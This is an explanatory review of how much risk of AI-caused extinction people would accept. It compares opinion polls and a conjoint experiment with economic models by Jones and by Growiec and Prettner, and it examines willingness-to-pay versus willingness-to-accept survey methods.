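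Few people seem to think that no benefits could justify AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the potential benefits, so at most about half can hold that view, and fewer if some respondents were neutral. 35.6% thought the potential benefits would make it irresponsible not to create AI. The AI Policy Institute (2026), which both polls and campaigns on AI safety, reports that a majority of likely voters prefer measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no rules. Most people who want AI to slow down would therefore probably go ahead with it given some combination of benefits and safety, but these polls don't show what that combination is.

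### Making people choose between safety and innovation

In a conjoint experiment, researchers show people pairs of options that differ in several features and ask which they prefer. For example, a house-hunter might choose between a large flat far from work and a small one nearby. The researchers assign the features at random, so they can estimate how much each one matters by comparing how often people choose options with and without it, rather than by asking people how important it is to them.

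Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Each respondent read about the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, then compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in that area. Each proposal would strengthen either AI innovation or people's safety against AI harms. Either governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally.

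Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals (about 56% versus 44%). The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were each about a quarter as large. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, and weakest in India and China. In China it was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), but it was without survey weights.

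The 12 points understate the preference for safety in a direct contest. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same objective, so safety could not affect the choice. If q is the share who chose the safety proposal when the other one favoured innovation, then:

```
0.56 = 0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57 × q
q ≈ 0.61
```

Safety won by about 61% to 39% in the experiment, a much smaller lead than in polls that ask about it directly. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely US voters in mid-September, 76% said they prioritised safety and 12% innovation. Americans had one of the stronger safety preferences in the experiment, so differences between countries probably explain little of this gap. Respondents can put safety first in a direct question without giving anything up, while in the experiment doing so could mean choosing a proposal with other features they disliked.

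About 39% of respondents failed an attention check that told them to select only "Radio" and "TikTok" from a list of news sources. The results were similar without them. Respondents also chose the proposal shown first 55.8% of the time, which suggests that many had only a weak preference between the proposals. That 11.6-point advantage over the second proposal was about half the difference that the choice between safety and innovation made in a direct contest. It did not bias the estimates, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions.

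People who considered AI risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly, so differences in the results partly reflect beliefs about the danger. Neither occupation nor trust in technology firms predicted whether people thought AI needed regulation. People's own jobs may affect their views on regulation less than a general expectation that AI will take jobs.

The experiment can't show how much risk people would accept, because it didn't attach amounts to "safety" and "innovation". A conjoint experiment could do so by varying the chance of extinction (0.1%, 1% or 2%) and the gain in life expectancy (between 5 and 20 years). Suppose raising the risk from 1% to 2% made people 10 percentage points less likely to choose an option, and each five extra years of life made them 5 percentage points more likely to. Ten extra years would then offset that increase in risk. With enough such comparisons,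 and an option to do without AI, researchers could estimate the highest risk people would accept for a given set of benefits.

### How people weigh perceived risks and benefits

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) used rating scales to measure the balance between AI's perceived risks and benefits. Each of 1,100 people in Germany saw a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next decade, such as raising living standards, creating jobs or seeing humans as a threat. On six-point scales, they rated how likely each was to happen, how risky it was to them personally, how useful it was and how positive or negative they felt about it overall.

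Perceived benefits and risks together explained 96.4% of the variation in overall value. Benefits had a standardised weight of 0.710 and risks −0.504, so a statement one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) higher in perceived benefit was 0.710 standard deviations higher in value if its perceived risk was the same. Benefits counted about 1.4 times as much as risks, which means that about 0.7 standard deviations of extra benefit made up for one standard deviation of extra risk.

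This doesn't necessarily conflict with the preference for safety that Lundgren and Tallberg found, because the two studies measured different things. A person can judge uses of AI mainly by how helpful they are and still want regulation to concentrate on safety, perhaps because they expect firms to innovate without regulators' help. The German weights also come from a list that runs from the everyday to the alarming, and a different list could have given different weights.

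The weights also can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe that people would accept. One standard deviation of perceived risk is a distance on a scale from "low-risk" to "high-risk", and nobody knows whether moving from 3 to 4 on that scale means twice the danger or ten times. People's estimates of how likely a statement was to come true also had no significant relation to how much they valued it. That makes sense when people are rating how good an outcome would be, but the risk they would accept depends on how they weigh an outcome's value by its probability.

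Brauner and colleagues also note that in earlier research on other technologies, people who saw a technology as risky tended to see it as less beneficial. If the same holds for AI, raising the stated risk in a survey may also lower the benefits that respondents imagine, even when the question says the benefits stay the same. Respondents would then accept less risk than they would if they believed the promised benefits.

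## What level of risk do economic models imply, and why do people name a lower one?

Economists can calculate an acceptance threshold without asking anyone about AI. They choose a utility function, which gives a number to each level of consumption, and fit it to the trade-offs people already make between money and small risks of death. They then solve for the risk of extinction at which AI stops being worthwhile.

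The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this method to a choice about whether to adopt AI in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). Adopting it would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year forever, but would carry a one-time risk of immediately killing everyone. The figures below come from the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

### From the value of a life to a utility function

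Jones starts from a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, or $250,000 per remaining year. He puts average consumption at around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times that amount. This ratio sets the value of being alive relative to having more to spend.

He also needs to know how much people gain from becoming richer. He assumes constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), which means people feel the same about gambling a given percentage of their consumption whether they are rich or poor. A single parameter, gamma (γ), measures how much they dislike such gambles. Suppose a coin toss will either double or halve someone's consumption permanently. A person with a gamma of 1 doesn't mind whether the toss goes ahead. A person with a gamma of 2 would give up 20% of their consumption to avoid it, and a person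 with a gamma of 3 would give up 31%.

Gamma also determines how quickly extra money loses its value. Each time consumption doubles, the value of another dollar falls to a half of what it was if gamma is 1, a quarter if it is 2 and an eighth if it is 3. The utility of consuming c for a year is:

```
u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)     if γ is not 1
u(c) = ū + log c                   if γ is 1 (log utility)
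```

Death has a utility of 0. When gamma is above 1, the term containing c is negative, so without the constant ū everyone would be better off dead. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. If c is measured in multiples of today's average, the functions are:

```
γ = 1:   u(c) = 6 + log c
γ = 2:   u(c) = 7 − 1/c
γ = 3:   u(c) = 6.5 − 1/(2c²)
```

All three equal 6 at today's consumption. With a gamma of 2, utility is 6.5 for someone twice as rich and 6.9 for someone ten times as rich, but it never reaches 7. CRRA utility is bounded like this whenever gamma is above 1, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is today if gamma is 2, and a twelfth better if it is 3. Log utility has no upper limit, but consumption would have to rise 400-fold to make life twice as good.

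These functions give the permanent rise in consumption that would make up for a one-off risk of death:

| Risk of death | Rise needed, γ = 1 | Rise needed, γ = 2 | Rise needed, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| 5% | 37% | 46% | 65% |
| 10% | 95% | 200% | No rise is enough |
| 20% | 350% | No rise is enough | No rise is enough |

Gamma hardly matters for a 1% risk, because a rise of 6% or 7% is too small for diminishing returns to have much effect, but for a 10% risk it determines whether any amount of money can compensate for the risk.

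### Jones's cutoffs

To compare the worlds with and without AI, Jones adds up the utility of all future years. He discounts it by 2% a year, of which 1% is the chance of dying from ordinary causes and 1% is impatience less the birth rate. If V is the total, the highest risk worth taking is:

```
cutoff = 1 − V(no AI) / V(AI)
```

This is the usual formula for an acceptance threshold when catastrophe has a value of 0. For a gamma of 2, the totals are:

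```
V(no AI) = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25  = 325
V(AI)    = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7
cutoff   = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%
```

The 350 is the value of living at the ceiling forever, and the number subtracted is what people miss by not being infinitely rich. Ordinary growth of 2% already gets them to 325, so AI can add at most 25. That is why the cutoff stays low even for what Jones calls a singularity, in which AI makes consumption infinite immediately. He reports these cutoffs:

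| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

A gamma of 1.01 is almost log utility. With exactly log utility, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for a singularity. Jones finds this implication unappealing, which he considers consistent with economists' usual preference for a gamma above 1.

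The working paper also contains a simpler model, in which society can use AI for as long as it likes, and each year brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction. With log utility, the best plan is to use AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, at a total risk of 33%. With a gamma of 2, the best plan is to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. But if the risk is 2% a year, society should never start, whatever the gamma.

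Society would choose the 33% risk but would tolerate a higher one. If the only choice were between keeping today's consumption and gambling on 55 times as much, someone with log utility would accept a risk of up to 40%.

In slides for a talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) summarised the cutoffs for a gamma of 2 or 3 as "2% or less", which fits the working paper's 1.9% but not its 4.9%.

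The same gamma can also produce different cutoffs for different people. If gamma is 2 and everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of 10% for someone who consumes half the average and 2.4% for someone who consumes twice the average. The poorer person has more to gain from growth and, in this model, less to lose by dying. A survey that recorded income could test whether poorer respondents accept more risk.

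### Why longer lives raise the cutoff so much

When gamma is 2, halving mortality raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 29.0%. The ceiling on utility limits how much people gain from extra consumption, but each extra year of life is worth as much as the years they already have. Jones writes that lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units".

Most of the 29% cutoff comes from longer lives rather than faster growth. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%, the same formula would give a cutoff of about 26%, only three percentage points lower.

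The assumed improvement is very large. Mortality in the model is 1% a year at every age, so halving it raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones argues that AI able to produce 10% growth would surely also reduce mortality, but he does not estimate by how much. Curing cancer and heart disease would not bring life expectancy anywhere near 200 years if people still aged. The 29% therefore illustrates how much living longer could matter, but it is not an estimate for any particular set of cures.

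### Why another model gives a far lower answer

Growiec and Prettner use the same family of utility functions but arrive at a much lower cutoff. In their main example, gamma is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% and AI raises growth to 30% a year. A planner acting for humanity would then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The maximum is 45% with log utility and about 0.001% with a gamma of 2.

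An earlier version of their paper treated a gamma of 2 as the realistic value, so changing it to 1.5 made the headline cutoff more than 200 times higher. If gamma is 1.5 and the risk keeps growing as people get richer, their planner would rather do without transformative AI.

Growiec and Prettner's cutoff for a gamma of 2 is thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9% because of how they value being alive, not because of higher growth, which should raise the cutoff. Jones sets his constant to match an estimate of the value of a statistical life, while Growiec and Prettner give subsistence consumption, the least a person can survive on, the same utility as death. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. They may have measured consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year.

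This assumption makes life extremely valuable relative to money. With a gamma of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption (compared with six in Jones's model), which corresponds to a VSL of around $700 million. If subsistence were $1,000 a year instead of one dollar, their cutoff would be about 9% for a gamma of 1.5 and 1.2% for a gamma of 2.

In both models, people should be much more cautious if their utility is bounded. But the 0.28% is not a good estimate of the risk real people would accept, because they do not value their lives at $700 million when they choose jobs or buy cars.

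### Can small risks show the value of a 1% risk?

Jones's 2025 slides accompany a paper that asks how much society should spend on making AI safer, assuming that AI will be developed anyway. Jones values a statistical life at $10 million, multiplies that by a 1% risk of death, and concludes that an average American would pay $100,000 to avoid the risk. That is more than GDP per person, which is about $85,000, but if the danger were 20 years away, people could spread the cost over that time at roughly 5% of GDP a year.

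How much society should spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In his main example, the risk is 1% and arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1%. But in a third of them it was zero, generally because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

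A high willingness to pay for safety doesn't imply a low acceptance threshold. A patient can pay a lot for a safer operation and still choose the dangerous one over no operation. Similarly, with log utility, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of extinction, but would still go ahead with AI at that risk if it couldn't be reduced.

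The $100,000 figure depends on people valuing a 1% risk at the same rate as the much smaller risks they meet at work or on the road. People could afford this sum, since it comes to $2,500 a year over 40 years, less than 5% of average consumption. Under the utility functions, the rate should also hold fairly well at 1%, as the first table shows. But the shape of these functions is an assumption, and people might fear a 1% chance of death far more than ten times as much as a 0.1% chance.

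With a gamma of 2, Jones's 4.9% cutoff rises to 8.7% if the VSL is $5 million and falls to 2.6% if it is $20 million. The VSL would have to be more than $50 million to bring the cutoff down to 1%. An error that large in the VSL seems unlikely for small private risks, but it is harder to rule out for a 1% chance that everyone dies.

### Where does gamma come from?

A small change in gamma has a much larger effect. Jones's formula gives a cutoff of 1.0% when gamma is 4, so if most people's gamma were 4 rather than 2, there would be no gap between his model and a 1% answer, at least when growth is the only benefit counted.

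Laboratory lotteries are one way to measure gamma, the degree of risk aversion. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), Charles Holt and Susan Laury gave participants ten choices between two lotteries. The safer lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last, so the point at which someone switched to the riskier lottery showed how much they disliked risk. Typical values of gamma were around 0.3 to 0.5. When Holt and Laury paid prizes up to 90 times larger, participants became noticeably more cautious.

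These values make no sense in Jones's model. With a gamma below 0.8, 10% growth forever has infinite value even after discounting, so the model implies people should accept any risk of extinction short of certainty.

Holt and Laury's gamma describes how people feel about the prize money on its own, and Jones's about everything they consume. Someone who consumes $40,000 a year and has a gamma of 2 in Jones's sense should be willing to pay less than a hundredth of a cent to remove the uncertainty from a coin toss between $3.85 and $0.10. Real people would pay much more, so they must be reacting to the prize itself rather than to its effect on their yearly consumption. A small lottery therefore can't show how much better their lives would be if they were 50 times richer.

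Neither Jones nor Growiec and Prettner rely on such lotteries. Jones uses values common in macroeconomics, while Growiec and Prettner cite estimates of risk aversion and of people's willingness to shift consumption between years. This evidence is better because it concerns a person's whole standard of living. But people's standard of living rarely changes much, whereas 10% growth for 50 years would make them almost 150 times richer. Nobody has observed whether utility approaches a ceiling when people are that rich.

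As Growiec and Prettner acknowledge, CRRA also uses a single number, gamma, to describe both a person's dislike of risk and their willingness to shift consumption between years. People might well be cautious about one and relaxed about the other. Gamma presumably varies between people too. Jones's slides suggest that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse, and Growiec and Prettner make a similar point about the leaders of AI companies. If so, the people building AI could have much higher thresholds than the public.

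### Does it matter whose lives count?

By design, Jones's 2025 calculation counts only the remaining lives of people who already exist. Adding one future generation as large as the present population raises the best level of spending from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

The effect on the cutoff depends on the discount rate. In *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), an individual discounts the future for both their own death and extinction, while for a society that also counts people born later, births offset deaths. Jones's 2023 model already subtracts the birth rate from the discount rate. If births add 1% a year, leaving them out would raise the discount rate from 2% to 3%, and the cutoff for a gamma of 2 would rise only slightly, from 4.9% to 5.5%.

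But someone who discounted the distant future at only 0.2% a year would have a cutoff of 1.0%, because they would have much more to lose. With log utility, patience raises the cutoff instead. Growiec and Prettner's cutoff for 30% growth rises from 34% at a discount rate of 5% to 88% at 0.2%, because a patient planner also cares more about the enormous wealth to come.

Caring more about the future can make a person in the model accept more risk if AI also lengthens lives, even when utility is bounded. In Jones's singularity example with a gamma of 2, discounting the future less lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if mortality halves. The cutoff rises in the second case because all future generations would live longer too.

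Discounting also leaves out the possibility that extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He adds that many people would see the two differently, which could lower the cutoffs.

### How far apart are the models and the surveys?

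For economic growth alone, the gap between Jones's model and people's answers may be small. With bounded utility, the model implies an acceptable risk of 1.9% or 4.9%, while Aaronson's threshold for knowledge was 2% and the median in the poll of effective altruists was 1%. Those answers concerned different benefits and came from very few people, so the similarity is only weak evidence that the model is right. But it does mean we can explain why someone would refuse a 5% risk in exchange for becoming richer without an elaborate theory of human error.

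The gap is much wider for the package in the Australian survey, in which half of the respondents refused a 1% risk in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. In Jones's model, 20 more years means raising life expectancy from 100 to 120. Leaving growth at 2% and giving no value at all to a stable climate, the cutoffs are:

| γ | Cutoff for 20 extra years of life |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% |
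| 2 | 8.6% |
| 3 | 8.5% |

Gamma barely matters here because the benefit is extra years of life rather than extra consumption. A different gamma therefore can't explain the Australian refusals, although it could explain a low answer to a question about growth.

Impatience doesn't easily explain the lower risks people name either. Jones's constant mortality rate spreads the gain over all ages, whereas the extra years would come at the end of life, so impatient people would give them less weight. But if every year of life is equally good, someone who expects to live exactly 40 more years and is offered 60 would have to discount the future by about 11% a year before a 1% risk became too high. People who discounted that steeply would see little point in saving for retirement.

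### Should one calculate the threshold or ask for it?

One argument for calculating the acceptable risk is that the calculation starts from choices with real consequences, whereas a survey respondent may have thought about the question for only a few seconds. The author also has to state every assumption, so others can test which ones matter, which they can't do with a respondent's answer of "1%". People often have trouble with small probabilities and with benefits they have never experienced, so their first answer may not follow from their own values.

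On the other hand, Jones's model includes consumption and years of life but leaves out lost jobs, dependence on machines and concern about who gets the money. It therefore can't show that someone who refuses AI for one of those reasons is mistaken. Jones says his purpose is to show what the answer depends on, not to give a precise one. His answers rise from 0.001% to 45% when gamma falls from 2 to 1, so the method can hardly settle what risk people would accept.

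A model of one average person is also of little use for estimating how thresholds differ across a population. None of the choices it relies on involved risking everyone's life, so applying it to that kind of risk requires an assumption that researchers can check only by asking people.

Asking people is therefore the better way to learn whether they see a shared risk as a different kind of choice, while calculation better shows whether their answers fit the rest of their preferences. Researchers could also combine the two by asking people about the model's assumptions. With a gamma of 2, unlimited wealth makes life only a sixth better, so a person would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death to get it. Researchers could ask people whether they would take that gamble with their own lives. Those who would accept a higher risk must have a lower gamma or a lower value of life than the model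 assumes.

### What could explain the gap?

For a gamma of 2, the model implies that a respondent should accept a risk of up to 8.6% in exchange for 20 extra years. If they refuse a 1% risk, they may care about more than their own life. Concern for other living people isn't enough to explain the refusal, since those people would also get the extra years, and counting them increases the gain and the loss in the same proportion. The respondent would have to care about something that extinction destroys and the package doesn't improve, such as the existence of future generations. To refuse a 1% risk on these grounds, they would have to consider extinction about nine times as bad as their own death, as many parents might. Others may refuse on moral grounds, however small the risk.

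The respondent may also be insensitive to probability. On hearing "a 1% chance that everyone dies", they may react to the idea of everyone dying and give little weight to the 1%. Someone who reacts this way would also refuse a 0.1% risk, and perhaps a 0.01% risk, without having compared any of these risks with the benefits.

Disbelief need not be extreme to produce the same answer. If the respondent thinks the extra years have only a one-in-ten chance of arriving, their threshold falls from 8.6% to 0.9%. Doubting the stated risk could also lead them to refuse. In both cases, the model's value for the promised package could still be correct.

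Uncertainty about the risk figure could lead even someone who trusts the survey to accept less risk. A person might accept a 1% risk from a well-understood operation but refuse a 1% risk from AI because the AI figure is only a best guess. If the real risk could be anywhere from almost nothing to 10%, a cautious person may decide as though it were close to 10%.

Finally, the utility function may be wrong in ways that changing gamma doesn't fix. The model assumes that an extra year at the end of life is as good as any other, but some people don't want to live to 105, and others expect to spend those years in poor health. Someone who places no value on the extra years has only the stable climate to weigh against the risk, and if they expect to be dead before the worst of global warming, even a small chance of catastrophe could seem too much.

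## Does it matter whether people are asked to pay for safety or to be paid for danger?

A contingent valuation survey can ask people how much they would pay to remove a risk of catastrophe (their willingness to pay, or WTP) or how much they would have to be paid to accept it (their willingness to accept, or WTA). For health and safety, WTA is often several times WTP.

### How to put a price on AI risk

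Respondents first need a scenario, which might say that experts put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next 20 years at 5%, and that a programme of government inspections would cut it to 4%. People may like or dislike the programme for reasons unrelated to the risk. Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues (2024), in *The value of safety or the value of the good?*, checked for this problem by asking a representative sample of Swedes what they would pay for eight different ways of protecting vulnerable road users. An AI survey could similarly ask about inspections, safety research and a pause, with the same reduction in risk for each.

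The scenario also needs a payment vehicle, a way for the money to change hands. A tax suits a shared risk better than a donation because people can leave donating to others. To measure WTA, the researcher could offer a tax cut or a yearly dividend. The vehicle can affect the result. Sayman and Onculer (2005), in *Effects of Study Design Characteristics on the WTA-WTP Disparity*, combined earlier studies and found that WTA and WTP differed more when people paid out of their own pockets than when they paid indirectly, for example through smaller tax reductions.

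The researcher then chooses a question format:

| Format | What the respondent does |
|---|---|
| Open-ended | Names the most they would pay |
| Payment card | Circles a sum on a printed list |
| Referendum | Votes yes or no to the programme at one stated cost |
| Repeated yes/no | Answers again at higher or lower costs |

Horowitz and McConnell (1999) note in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* that open-ended questions give people no incentive to reveal the most they would pay. People might name a low sum to keep their bill down if they expect the programme to go ahead anyway, or an enormous one if they never expect a bill. With a single yes/no question, people do best by answering honestly, provided they believe their answer could affect the decision. Repeating the question removes that advantage, because respondents may start to bargain.

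We know of no contingent valuation survey of AI catastrophe. Jones's figure of $100,000 for avoiding a 1% risk, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, comes from a calculation, not a survey.

### From yes and no to a distribution

Researchers can vary the price between respondents, just as they can vary the stated probability. Suppose 70% would pay $50 a year for the AI programme, 45% would pay $500 and 20% would pay $5,000. Then 30% have a WTP below $50, 25% between $50 and $500, 25% between $500 and $5,000, and 20% of $5,000 or more. The median is between $50 and $500. If the researchers assign each person the lowest value in their range, the mean is about $1,140, of which the top 20% contribute $1,000.

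To get more exact figures, researchers fit a curve through the answers. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, did this for the benefits of AI rather than its risks. In March 2026, they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all tools like ChatGPT for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each respondent saw one of seven sums, from $1 to $500, picked at random. The fitted curve has two parameters, α and β:

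```
share accepting = 1 / (1 + exp(−α − β × log(sum)))
median WTA      = exp(−α / β)
```

The median, the sum at which half of users would accept, was about $11. The mean was $124.50, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues capped the calculation at $500, which 12% of respondents refused. The published mean and median imply a slope, β, of about 0.41. If the curve continued at that slope, raising the cap to $1,000 would lift the mean to about $200 and removing the cap would make it infinite, while the median would stay at $11.

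In a WTA survey about extinction, many more people would presumably refuse the highest offer, so the mean would mostly reflect the researcher's cap. If more than half refused, there would be no median either. A WTP survey is less affected by very high values because nobody can pay more than they have.

### Two prices for the same risk

Standard economic theory predicts that, for a large risk of death, the amount people would demand to accept the risk (WTA) will be higher than the amount they would pay to avoid it (WTP). One reason is that income limits what people can pay but not what they can demand. Another is that money is a poor substitute for survival. Compensation for a lost bus pass can be spent on taxis, but someone who dies can't use compensation at all. Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, showed that the two measures can differ widely when a good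 has few substitutes.

Suppose a person's utility is 5 at present and 0 if they are dead, slightly less than the 6 in Jones's model. Consumption, c, is measured in units of what they would otherwise consume over their lifetime, so it is 1 today. For a 10% risk of death, the two sums solve these equations:

```
Paying to remove the risk:      u(1 − WTP) = 0.9 × u(1) = 4.5
Being paid to take it on:       0.9 × u(1 + WTA) = u(1) = 5
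```

With log utility, u(c) is 5 + log c. To avoid the risk, the person would give up at most 39% of consumption, the point at which log(1 − WTP) equals −0.5. To accept the risk, they would need a utility of 5.56 if they survive, which requires 74% more consumption. With a gamma of 2, u(c) is 6 − 1/c, and the person would give up at most 33% of consumption to avoid the risk but need at least 125% more to accept it. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that means paying up to about $13,000 a year for life to avoid the risk, or receiving at least an extra $50,000 a year to accept it.

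| Risk of death | Pays, log utility | Requires, log utility | Pays, γ = 2 | Requires, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 39% | 74% | 33% | 125% |
| 20% | 63% | 249% | 50% | No sum is enough |

With a gamma of 2, utility never reaches 6 in this example, so no payment would compensate for a risk above one in six. Someone with these preferences would give up half their consumption to escape a 20% risk, yet would refuse any payment to take it on.

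With log utility, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model would pay at least 70% of yearly consumption, rather than 39%, to remove a 10% risk, because being alive has a higher value in their model.

A person's WTA contains the same information as their acceptance threshold. If extra consumption were the only benefit of AI, someone who required 125% more consumption to take a 10% risk would have a threshold of 10% for AI that raised consumption by 125%. Their WTP does not convert to a threshold as directly. With a gamma of 2, they would pay 33% of their consumption to remove the 10% risk, but they would accept a risk of only 4.8% for AI that raised their consumption by 33%.

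People may not follow these formulas for the smallest risks. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about whether courts should stop experiments that might destroy the Earth, reports Judge Richard Posner's conjecture that people might demand nothing for bearing a minuscule risk. The formulas imply that a person who consumes $40,000 a year should want 20 cents a year for a one-in-a-million risk, but hardly anyone would bother to ask for so little.

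### How large the gap is in surveys

At a 1% risk, the two sums in the table are almost the same, and at the much smaller risks in most safety surveys they should be practically identical. In Horowitz and McConnell's review of 45 studies, however, WTA averaged 7.2 times WTP across all goods. A few very high ratios pulled up that average, and the median was 2.6.

| Type of good | Average WTA ÷ WTP |
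|---|---|
| Public goods and others without a market | 10.4 |
| Health and safety | 10.1 |
| Ordinary private goods, such as mugs | 2.9 |
| Lotteries | 2.1 |
| Receiving something sooner or later | 2.0 |

The less a good resembles something people buy in shops, the higher the ratio of what they demand to give it up to what they would pay to get it. A lower risk of AI catastrophe would be both a safety measure and a public good, so its ratio might well be around ten or more.

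Even these figures leave out some of the strongest refusals, because some researchers discarded respondents who said they would not accept the trade on any terms. This lowers the average WTA. Horowitz and McConnell excluded one British safety survey because 81% of its respondents gave that answer. In theory, a modest sum should be enough for the small risks in ordinary safety surveys, so many of those people were probably objecting to the question. But the same answer could be a sincere valuation when the risk of extinction is above one in six.

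A later review, Tunçel and Hammitt's *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (2014), found a ratio of 3.3 overall and 6.2 for environmental goods. They analysed the logarithm of each ratio, which gives extreme values less weight and probably explains part of the difference from 7.2. The gap was smaller for ordinary private goods, and they concluded that hypothetical questions could not be its only cause.

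### Preference or inexperience?

*Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect* (Horowitz and McConnell, 2000) tests whether a lack of substitutes could explain ratios this large, using a result by the economist Robert Sugden. Suppose someone would pay $2 for a mug but would want $6 to part with one they already owned. By definition, having $6 and no mug is as good to them as having the mug, so if they were given an extra $6, they should be willing to spend all of it on the mug. The extra $6 has raised their willingness to pay from $2 to $6, or by 67 cents for every dollar of extra income.

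If a lack of substitutes explained why people demand more to accept a loss than they would pay to avoid it, the average ratio between the two amounts for mugs would imply that people spend two-thirds of a pay rise on mugs, which is implausible. The ratio for health and safety would imply that they spend about 90 cents of each extra dollar on the one improvement in the survey. Studies that compare richer and poorer respondents find much smaller effects of income on willingness to pay. Horowitz and McConnell conclude that a lack of substitutes can't account for the gap.

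Their argument is convincing for mugs and for small risks, but less so for a large risk of extinction. In the log-utility example, the person gives up 39% of their consumption to remove a 10% risk, so they would quite plausibly spend 45 cents of an extra dollar on the same thing. Hanemann's explanation could therefore be right for a 10% chance of catastrophe, even though it fails for most of the goods economists have studied. It still would not explain a tenfold gap at a 1% chance.

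The usual psychological explanation for the gap is that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. Someone who owns a mug sees selling it as a loss, so they ask more for it than a buyer, who sees it as a gain, would pay. If people think about safety in the same way, the gap reflects a real preference, and a researcher who used WTP to measure the harm of a new risk would understate that harm.

Others think the gap comes mostly from inexperience. *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity* considers the possibility that people are unsure what an unfamiliar good is worth to them. Cautious buyers will then offer little and cautious sellers will ask a lot, in case they have misjudged its value. If that is the main cause, the gap should shrink as people gain experience with the good.

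It does for some goods. Shogren, Shin and Kliebenstein (1994), in *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, had participants trade repeatedly. Willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) converged for candy bars and mugs, but for a lower health risk the gap persisted even after repeated trading with full information. According to Horowitz and McConnell's review, the ratio of WTA to WTP for health fell after the first round, but the five experiments had only about 60 participants in total.

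The two reviews differ on methods that reward honest answers. Horowitz and McConnell found larger gaps with such methods, which suggests that careless or strategic answers do not explain the gap. Tunçel and Hammitt found smaller gaps with those methods, and also among people experienced in valuing the good. *What Can I Get For It?* (2014) describes in its introduction a field with "no agreed explanation".

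The economist Jerry Hausman regards the gap as one of several reasons to distrust contingent valuation altogether. According to the OECD, he thinks respondents make up their answers on the spot and that no number would be better. He would rather leave such valuations to experts. But experts on AI have no special knowledge of other people's preferences, so asking them is a poor way to find out how much risk the public would accept.

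Learning can also do little to narrow the gap here. People can adjust their price for a mug through repeated trades, but they can't learn to price extinction by experiencing it repeatedly. Horowitz and McConnell make a similar point about public policy in general, where people rarely get to know what they are valuing. Whatever causes the gap, researchers should expect a large one in a survey about AI catastrophe.

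### Which measure fits AI?

If the amount people would pay for safety and the amount they would accept for danger differ by a factor of ten, the choice between them matters more than most details of survey design. Horowitz and McConnell describe it as a choice about property rights. Asking what people would pay assumes that others are entitled to create the risk, while asking what they would accept assumes that those people are entitled to be free of it.

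One argument for WTA is that someone who wants to build a technology that might kill everyone would be adding a risk that other people do not yet bear, so it seems odd to ask those people what they would pay to stop it. If a company wanted to store explosives next to a school, few would think the parents should have to outbid it. Using WTP also gives poor people less influence, because they can pay less even if they value their lives just as much. Horowitz and McConnell note that WTA is often the right measure for environmental policy too, since environmental quality can usually only get worse, although analysts tend to use WTP.

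One argument for using willingness to pay (WTP) is that a world without AI risk may no longer be possible. Companies are already developing advanced AI, so making it safer takes money that could have gone to hospitals or schools, and people can only decide how much of their limited income to spend on it. Using willingness to accept (WTA) would also let a minority who refuse any compensation block a technology that could save other people's lives. A patient waiting for a cure might reasonably feel entitled to the expected progress and see a pause as taking something from them.

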